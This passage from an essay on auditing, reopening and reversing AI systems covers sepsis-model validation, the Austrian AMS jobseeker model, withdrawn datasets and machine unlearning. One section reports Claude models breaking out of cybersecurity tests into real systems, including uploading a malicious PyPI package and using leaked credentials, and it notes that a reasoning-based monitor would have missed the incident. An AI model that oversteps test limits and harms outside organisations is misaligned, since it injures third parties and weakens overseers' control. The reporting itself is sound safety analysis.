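Sullivan's argument is strongest for scientists who want to learn about disease. A patient who disputes a score is asking about the model itself, and Sullivan accepts that opacity can make that question hard to answer. For a claim such as Wu and Zhang's about criminal faces, an investigator should first examine the link between the model and what it is supposed to detect, since even a complete circuit diagram of the model could not make police photographs and company portraits comparable. At the hospital, where doctors have good reason to believe that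 pneumonia shows on X-rays, the investigator could start by comparing the model's errors on portable and fixed scanners. This comparison needs only the stored images, the scores and the eventual diagnoses.

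## What gets a system in use reopened, and who may open it?

Repairers came to Latour's projector because the screen went dark. If the imaginary hospital's pneumonia software became less accurate, its screens would look the same, because the model gives a score to any image of the right size, even a photograph of a cat. The surrounding software can reject missing or damaged files, but those checks wouldn't catch an intact image from an unfamiliar scanner.

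A single wrong score doesn't prove a fault either. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a score of 0.87, about 13 will not have pneumonia. Only the error rate can reveal a problem, and one doctor rarely sees enough cases to notice a change. Suppose a new scanner reduces the share of correct flags from 80 to 60 per cent. A doctor who gets five flags a week can expect four to be right before the change and three after, a difference that often arises by chance. Missed cases are even harder to notice, because the software raises no flag and the patient may come back a week later to a different doctor.

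To find such a fault, someone has to collect the scores and outcomes of many patients and compare them, usually without a breakdown to prompt the search.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know as soon as possible who is developing it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that gave each patient a regularly updated risk score. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

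One adopter was the University of Michigan's health system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients there over about ten months in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of their 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored a stay with sepsis higher than a stay without it only 63 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. This is an "area under the curve" of 0.63, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

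At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 183 of the flagged cases were patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Wong, Otles and colleagues studied the sepsis model because, they explained, hospitals were using it widely although nobody had adequately evaluated it. No disaster prompted the study. Doctors had been diagnosing sepsis all along, so a case the model missed could look like an ordinary diagnosis, and a false alarm could look like excess caution.

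Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis, which Epic had defined using hospital billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author, Karandeep Singh, accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise". A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, and a warning is useful only if it comes early enough.

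The comparison didn't require the model's formula, which was not especially complicated. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with fixed coefficients, which means it added up facts about the patient, each with a set weight. The model was opaque mostly because of secrecy, the first kind of opacity on Burrell's list. One of the facts the model used was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score partly repeated the doctors' suspicions.

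Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold to catch 60 per cent of the cases.

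| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At these thresholds, a score of 30 would raise an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases without noticing. The last row is included because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if there is no blood count yet. Patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then had no usable score, and the accuracy figures don't include them.

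Staff would still have to look at 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Those still using the first version may not all have had Michigan's experience. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of that version with results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, and a hospital that has never run its own test doesn't know where in that range it falls.

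### A published formula in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, was much less secretive about its model. The consultancy that built it published a description in 2018, including the coefficients of one version. The model was a regression, like Epic's first, and estimated a jobseeker's chance of finding work. It subtracted 0.14 from the underlying sum for a woman and 0.70 for anyone over 50. Critics could object to those numbers as soon as they read them.

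The service sorted people into three groups. Those with at least a 66 per cent chance of three months' work in the next seven months went into the top group, and those with less than a 25 per cent chance of six months' work in two years went into the bottom one. The service planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group. Caseworkers were supposed to make the final decision.

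Jarke and Heuer pointed out that how caseworkers used that freedom cannot be learned from the formula. A caseworker who saw that the software had put someone in the bottom group might disagree, look for a cheaper course, or expect less of the person from then on. Knowing how often caseworkers overruled the model would not be enough either. If they changed one classification in twenty, the model might be good, or they might be too busy to challenge its classifications.

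A better test would record caseworkers' own assessments before they saw the score, then count how often they changed their assessments and in which direction. It would not require knowing any of the coefficients. Researchers needed patients' outcomes to find the fault in Michigan, but in Austria they would have needed to observe the staff.

### Reopening the records of AI tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This disclosure led Anthropic to reopen and search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection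 open.

Nothing in the transcripts obviously signalled a fault, as a dark screen would. The tests asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers, and a model that spends hours breaking into real ones produces a similar record. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others. In August, while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, staff found another set of tests with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

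Anthropic published a longer assessment in September. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million this first scan selected and found no further incident of similar severity.

In its September assessment, the company also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' chains of thought repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. It now conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had written.

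Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which reached the internet at its 30th action and took about 1,850 more. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.

To find out whether the model had really mistaken the internet for a simulation, researchers tried several experiments:

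- They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the surrounding history. The copies classed 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for about 1 per cent.
- They restarted the model just before it committed to the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went on acting outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, with or without the added signs.
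- They added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing. It found no attempts to hide the actions and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

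With a full transcript and an unchanged model, researchers can replay the same moment with one line altered. The repairers in Latour's lecture hall could not do this, since nobody can return a projector to the minute before it failed. The replays are imperfect. In longer ones, another Claude model made up the replies of the outside systems, and each restarted run inherited whatever the model had already done. Even so, the experiments are better evidence than the model's own account, which had misled the company in July.

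Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare the quotations with the original, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests of the model's internal activity. Language models graded many of the results, and the staff could not verify every judgement by hand. METR has an agreement to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to more transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

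Companies can also build monitors that make the next failure easier to notice. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found that those designed to block actions as they happened did well. A monitor that checked the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the surroundings as simulated and the monitor, relying on that description, detected no real harm. A monitor that relies on a system's own explanation can therefore fail when that explanation is wrong.

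In a separate case, the first report came from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August that Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had left the internet connected on purpose. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October alongside an independent report, so readers could compare two accounts of the same runs.

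### Who gets in, and what they may publish

Michigan's researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital had the scores and the patients' records. Few outsiders have comparable data for the leading AI models, and most depend on the developer's permission. The terms of that permission can vary greatly, as METR's dealings with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show.

In September METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had access to the model for ten working days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a section of a company report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part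 of it, but did neither.

By then Anthropic had announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the terms. Six METR staff get company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

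The first major test of such access came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the categories announced in October allowed. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Nothing had been redacted from the October review, but Jurkovic and her colleagues had worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, and evaluators who see more also see more that a company will want to keep secret.

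A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version of METR's report, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In the letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explains that the missing material could help other developers move faster, and accepts that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same heading, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne reasonably argues that Anthropic can keep the material from competitors without keeping it from Parliament.

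OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. The European Commission, by contrast, gets its powers from the EU's AI Act.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreement with the company | Separate agreements with the company | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| What they can see | Internal tools and documents, and what employees tell them | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Documents on request, and the model itself, if necessary including source code |
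| What they can publish | Their own assessments, with redactions | Their own findings, with redactions and possible delays | Must protect trade secrets and source code |
| What they can impose | Nothing | Nothing | Restrictions on a model, its withdrawal from the market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that gives access voluntarily can withhold it. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An evaluator who wants to be invited back may hesitate to write a harsh report. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, such as holding no shares in the company.

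The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model without being asked, but only when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating risks on a European scale, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. Such a warning could lead to an investigation before anything has visibly failed. However, the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not apply to some incidents like Anthropic's.

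Outsiders with time to look can find faults that have caused no incident. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic notified the organisations that Claude models broke into, but none of the three arrangements gives those organisations a right to inspect anything.

### The case for leaving the box shut

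All this inspection takes a lot of work, and some philosophers doubt that trusting a system requires seeing inside it. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued this about medical AI in 2021. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that people can justifiably trust a process that is usually right, just as they already rely on their eyesight without being able to explain how it works. The view applies an older theory of knowledge to computers.

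In earlier work with Nico Formanek, Durán listed the kinds of evidence that can show that a computational process is reliable. People can check the software against its specification and its results against the world, and see whether the results hold when the assumptions change. They can also consider the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma add that demands for transparency tend to move the problem of trust rather than solve it, because if a second program explains the first, someone has to decide whether to trust the second. The transcoders that researchers use to trace circuits raise the same problem. Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability is always enough, though, since a doctor may have good reason to believe a result and still have to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

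The sepsis case supports an important part of their argument. The Michigan researchers showed that the model was unreliable by comparing its scores with outcomes. Even a perfect explanation of every score would not have shown how many cases the model missed. The comparison was enough for a hospital to decide whether to switch the alerts off.

But a doctor in 2020 who followed the list loosely would have trusted the model, because its developer had reported good test results and hundreds of hospitals were using it. Reliabilists can fairly reply that widespread use is not a record of success unless someone has noted how the predictions turned out. Their theory specifies what evidence doctors need, but not who should collect it.

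Even careful outside testing leaves much unknown. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had eventually taken cultures and given antibiotics. If both the doctors and the model overlooked a patient with sepsis, the test would record the model's low score as correct. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes it less likely that alerts distorted the results much.

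The study was not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives, and its results cannot show why a particular patient got a low score. The Michigan comparison alone could not have revealed the antibiotics problem, because finding it required knowing what went into the model.

The results are also specific to particular hospitals. A reliabilist can handle this by defining the process narrowly, as one version of the model used with one threshold in one hospital. That seems the right way to state reliabilism, but it makes the view more demanding than it first sounds. If the hospital retrains the model or its laboratory takes longer to report blood counts, the earlier evidence may no longer apply and someone has to test again.

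The evidence that Mythos 5 was reliable came from tests that had never included the situation in which it failed, a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in the new exercise, so the result doesn't establish how often they would do the same on the real internet.

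## Once opened, can a dataset or model be changed back?

If a hospital finds that its software misses pneumonia in intensive care patients, it can switch the software off immediately, but whether it can fix it depends on what "reversible" means. In the weakest sense, someone can look inside again, like the investigator who learned from the datasheet that the developer had discarded blurred images from portable scanners. Revising goes further, because the developer restores those images and trains a new model to replace the old one from then on. Undoing means removing something so completely that the result is as if it had never been there, which a patient may want if she withdraws consent for the use of her X-rays.

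People can inspect, revise or undo a dataset or model without doing the other two. Anyone could inspect ImageNet's labels for people during the ten years before its makers revised them, and most developers kept using the old version afterwards. Introna asked only that people be able to inspect and revise, because he denied that reversibility means returning to an original state. Undoing can even prevent inspection, because nobody can inspect a dataset or model that someone has deleted.

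### What makes a choice hard to reverse

Latour's collaborator Michel Callon defined irreversibility in his chapter of *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991). He was interested in what he called translations, in which one actor defines what another is and does. A machine defines its worker as an operator, for example, though the worker may refuse the part. For Callon, the irreversibility of a translation depends on two things:

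- how far it has become impossible to go back to a point where it was only one option among others
- how far it shapes the translations that come after it.

People find out how irreversible an arrangement is only when they try to change it. Callon holds that every translation is "in principle reversible", but in practice reversal gets harder as the number of connections grows, because anyone who redefines one part of a tightly connected network has to redefine its neighbours too. He gives the examples of a skilled machinist, who cannot work without his machine, and strict plug standards, which rule out appliances that don't fit.

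In machine learning, one of Callon's two conditions can hold without the other. If the hospital keeps every original X-ray, its developer can go back to when the size of the training images was undecided and choose 512 pixels a side instead of 224. But many networks pretrained on ImageNet take 224-by-224-pixel images, so a developer who wants to build on one has a reason to keep that size, as with the plug. By contrast, a small model that only one clinic uses may have influenced nothing else, but if someone has deleted its training data, nobody can go back and train it differently.

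Test data is easier to replace than training data. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) points out that researchers can immediately run a new benchmark on models already tested on the old one. A better training dataset has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In April 2019 two widely used image datasets disappeared from their official websites after critics and journalists revealed that companies linked to mass surveillance were using them. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million pictures of "celebrities", many of them fairly ordinary people who had not been asked for consent. DukeMTMC came from video of people on Duke University's campus, and researchers used it to test software that follows a person from one camera to the next.

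Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined how researchers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the two datasets were withdrawn. They analysed 946 papers that cited these datasets, a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or something derived from one of the three. For the two withdrawn datasets, they read a fifth of the papers they had found. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times, which implies several hundred uses in all. Some of those papers may report work that began before the withdrawal, but researchers who started afterwards could still get the data. MS-Celeb-1M was available from file-sharing sites and an internet archive, and 20 online repositories still offered models trained on it.

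As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, the original DukeMTMC was no longer available. This made little difference, because 72 of its 73 uses were through derivatives. The most popular derivative was a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same person in images from different cameras. Someone could make such a set automatically from the original annotations, with far less work than filming and labelling people again. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, and 21 of them made a new application possible. One added face masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild, to help software recognise people who cover their faces.

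The withdrawals also made it harder to know what the rules were. Microsoft's page for MS-Celeb-1M now held only filler text, and the DukeMTMC address no longer worked, so visitors could not learn from either that they should stop using the data. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had taken its dataset down because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics guidelines, but not through the dataset's official channels. The licences disappeared with the websites. The MS-Celeb-1M licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset repeated that restriction.

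In Callon's terms, the datasets had shaped too many later choices for their makers to withdraw them on their own. Peng and colleagues therefore want creators to look after a dataset throughout its life, including by announcing any retraction clearly wherever copies or derivatives remain. They also want conferences to make authors check whether their data has been retracted. These measures would help researchers who are willing to stop using a retracted dataset but don't know about the retraction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures don't address people who mean harm.

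*Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critical audit of the image collection LAION-400M, cites the same persistence and opposes retraction altogether. It argues that closing a dataset after an audit does little about its underlying problems, and that researchers rarely get to see collections of that size. These are good reasons to keep a dataset with insulting captions open to critics, but poor ones when the people in the pictures want them removed or when possessing the pictures is a crime. In those cases, a sealed copy for approved researchers might be better than publication or deletion.

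### How LAION-5B was repaired

LAION-5B, a successor to LAION-400M, is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that published the list, withdrew it and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

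LAION (2024) describes the repair. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada keep lists of hashes, short codes that identify a known image without showing it. In early 2023, LAION had calculated hashes for the images in its own dataset to stop anyone from slipping in false images, so it could check these hashes against the lists without opening any images. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and released a new list of about 5.5 billion links in August 2024.

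People with an old copy can delete every entry that is missing from the new list. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, so comparing the two lists does not reveal which links were illegal. The revision worked because each link was still a separate item and a record kept for another purpose turned out to be useful.

ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the old list. One of them, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it the day before LAION's announcement. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

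Corrections to text also often fail to reach copies. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that a scientific collection within the Dolma corpus contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted, 79 per cent of them with no mention of the retraction. Gracia relied on one AI model for nearly all the readings and co-founded a company that makes related tools, so the figures need independent checking.

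A further experiment by Gracia suggests that labelling corrections may be a simple remedy. Gracia gave five language models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law side by side, and they chose the corrected one 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When labels gave each version's date and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99 per cent of the time. But the labels made the task easy, and they appeared in the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels in training data would help.

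### Ink in a lake

Thylstrup, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Politics of data reuse in machine learning systems*, argue that training breaks data up and recombines it, whereas companies and governments treat data as separate parcels that they can follow, share and withdraw. Each round of training also changes the model that the next round starts from. When developers reuse the early layers of a trained network for a different task, they carry over traces of the original data. A model for a harmless purpose may therefore contain traces of data that people have good reason to object to.

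Thylstrup and colleagues call these connections "reuse entanglements". They conclude that audits that trace data from origin to end point, and policies of deleting whatever proves harmful, are based on a mistaken picture. They quote a leaked document in which Facebook privacy engineers compare users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and ask, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?"

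The argument is strong for trained weights, especially for layers passed from one model to another. But Thylstrup and colleagues go too far when they call tracing impossible, because Peng and colleagues traced dozens of derivatives, though with much manual work.

The hospital's developer could use a complete training log to find which updates used an X-ray, but not to remove the X-ray's effect from the model, because every later update started from weights that the X-ray had already changed.

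The Facebook engineers were also describing their company's decision to build its systems "with open borders". A developer who expects deletion requests can design a system to keep data separate from the start.

### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, propose such walls. They begin with a strict definition of what it means to remove a record's influence. Training involves chance, so there is no single model that a developer would have got without the record, only a range of models, some more probable than others. Unlearning succeeds if training with the record and then removing it gives exactly the same range, with the same probabilities, as training without it. Retraining from scratch always meets this standard, but it is expensive. Their method, a form of exact unlearning, reduces the expense:

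1. Divide the training data at random into equal parts, called shards, with each record in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let no information pass between the models.
3. To classify a new case, give it to all the models and take a majority vote or average their scores.
4. When someone withdraws a record, delete it and retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

Suppose there are one million records in 20 shards. One deletion means retraining on the 49,999 records left in its shard, and 19 of the 20 models stay as they are. Ten deletions will usually fall in several different shards. If the developer handles *K* deletions together, with *N* records in *S* shards, the average number of records to train on again is:

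*N* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ] − *K*

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one deletion falls in a given shard. For ten deletions it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, so on average eight of the 20 shards need retraining.

| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Records to train on again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49,999 |
| 10 | 8.0 | about 401,000 |
| 20 | 12.8 | about 641,000 |
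| 60 | 19.1 | about 954,000 |

At 60 deletions, or three per shard, the saving has almost disappeared. Bourtoule and colleagues expect far fewer deletions in practice, roughly one per million records.

They also divide each shard into slices and add the slices to training one at a time, saving a copy of the weights before each new slice. These copies serve the same purpose as the checkpoints of open models. After a deletion, retraining can start from the last copy made before the withdrawn record was added. For a single deletion, this saves up to a third of the remaining work on average, but it requires storing all the copies.

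The method reduces accuracy because each model trains on only a twentieth of the data. On two simple tasks, using shopping records and pictures of house numbers, the loss was under two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task, an ordinary network had the right category among its top five predictions for about 93 per cent of images, and the sharded version lost 16 to 19 points when the models voted. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per category, so with 20 shards each model trains on only about 64. Averaging the models' scores instead of counting votes reduced the average loss to about 12 points.

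Starting each model from a network already trained on public images reduced the loss to about two points. But the guarantee then covers only the records in the shards, so someone whose photograph is among the public images cannot have it removed this way. Bourtoule and colleagues make the same objection to a rival method that starts from public data.

With 20 shards, the imaginary hospital would have 400 X-rays in each, which may well be too few. The hospital would also have to put all of a patient's images in one shard, or a single withdrawal could mean retraining several models. Above all, the developer has to choose the method before training begins, so a hospital that already has an ordinary model would need to retrain from scratch.

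### Adjusting the weights afterwards

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, consider retraining from scratch infeasible for large language models. The usual alternative is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of a trained model. In the simplest version, the algorithm changes the weights to raise the penalty on the unwanted text, whereas ordinary training lowers it. The algorithm also continues ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's remaining abilities. This takes far less computation than retraining, but there is no proof that the unwanted text has stopped influencing the model.

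Developers often judge the result by asking the model about the deleted material. Goel and colleagues examined the model's internal activity instead. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a passage belonged to the material the model was supposed to have forgotten, and it could do so after all the major methods they tested. They then compared each model before and after unlearning, and split the information about which passages were in the deleted set:

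information in the original model = information removed + information still present afterwards

Models that retained more information about the deleted text were also more vulnerable to known methods of reconstructing it. A classifier like this can respond partly to a passage's subject or style, so the fairest comparison is with a model that never trained on the text. Even so, the result suggests that a model's answers alone are not enough to judge whether the deletion worked.

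Other evaluations reached similar conclusions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found that methods with excellent scores on a standard test left most of the targeted information recoverable, almost as much as before unlearning. They tested a small model, and larger ones may behave differently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists studies from 2024 to 2026 in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back, sometimes after further training on harmless material. A developer could therefore accidentally reverse a deletion during a routine update.

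*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing a forgetting test shows only how a model behaves under that test's conditions. The information may still be accessible in another language, for instance. More varied tests can strengthen the evidence of forgetting, but they can't prove that the information is inaccessible.

On this evidence, approximate unlearning revises a model without undoing what it learned. This may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to stop repeating an outdated address and can keep checking the answers, but it is not enough for a patient who wants her records removed, especially if the company plans to publish the weights.

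### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can avoid the difficulty by ordering a company to destroy the whole model. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* describes this remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, as a tool the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has. The remedy is meant to stop a company from keeping a product it built on data it had no right to use.

The best-known case is Everalbum, a photo storage app company. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* explains that the FTC alleged the company had misled users about a feature that was on by default, and had kept photographs it promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

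The settlement gave Everalbum ninety days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted them. An earlier FTC order about data illegally collected from Facebook users contained similar wording.

The phrase "in part" means the regulator does not have to prove how much each photograph contributed to the weights. It also makes the remedy harsh, since a company could lose a model built mostly on data it had the right to use. Good provenance records would at least let the company show which of its models were trained without the photographs.

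The FTC may be losing interest in orders to delete data and algorithms. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March that such deletion is among the steps that "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A deletion order works only on copies that someone can find. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it for everyone at once. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer without contacting the company again. The company usually has no list of these people and no way to switch off their copies.

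Users also change the copies by training them further or combining them with other models, and publish the results under new names. Even a slight change to the weights gives the file a different hash, so the matching that worked for LAION's images would miss it. Users also can't remove one dataset's influence by comparing the model with a corrected version, the way they can remove a link from a dataset by comparing two lists.

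When Runway took the old Stable Diffusion off Hugging Face, it made the model harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it still had it. A developer can also publish a warning and a better model, and ask other websites to remove their copies. The history of MS-Celeb-1M suggests that many users will keep using the original anyway, some because they never heard about the problem.

Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to reopen, because outsiders can inspect and revise it without asking permission, but the developer can no longer undo the release.
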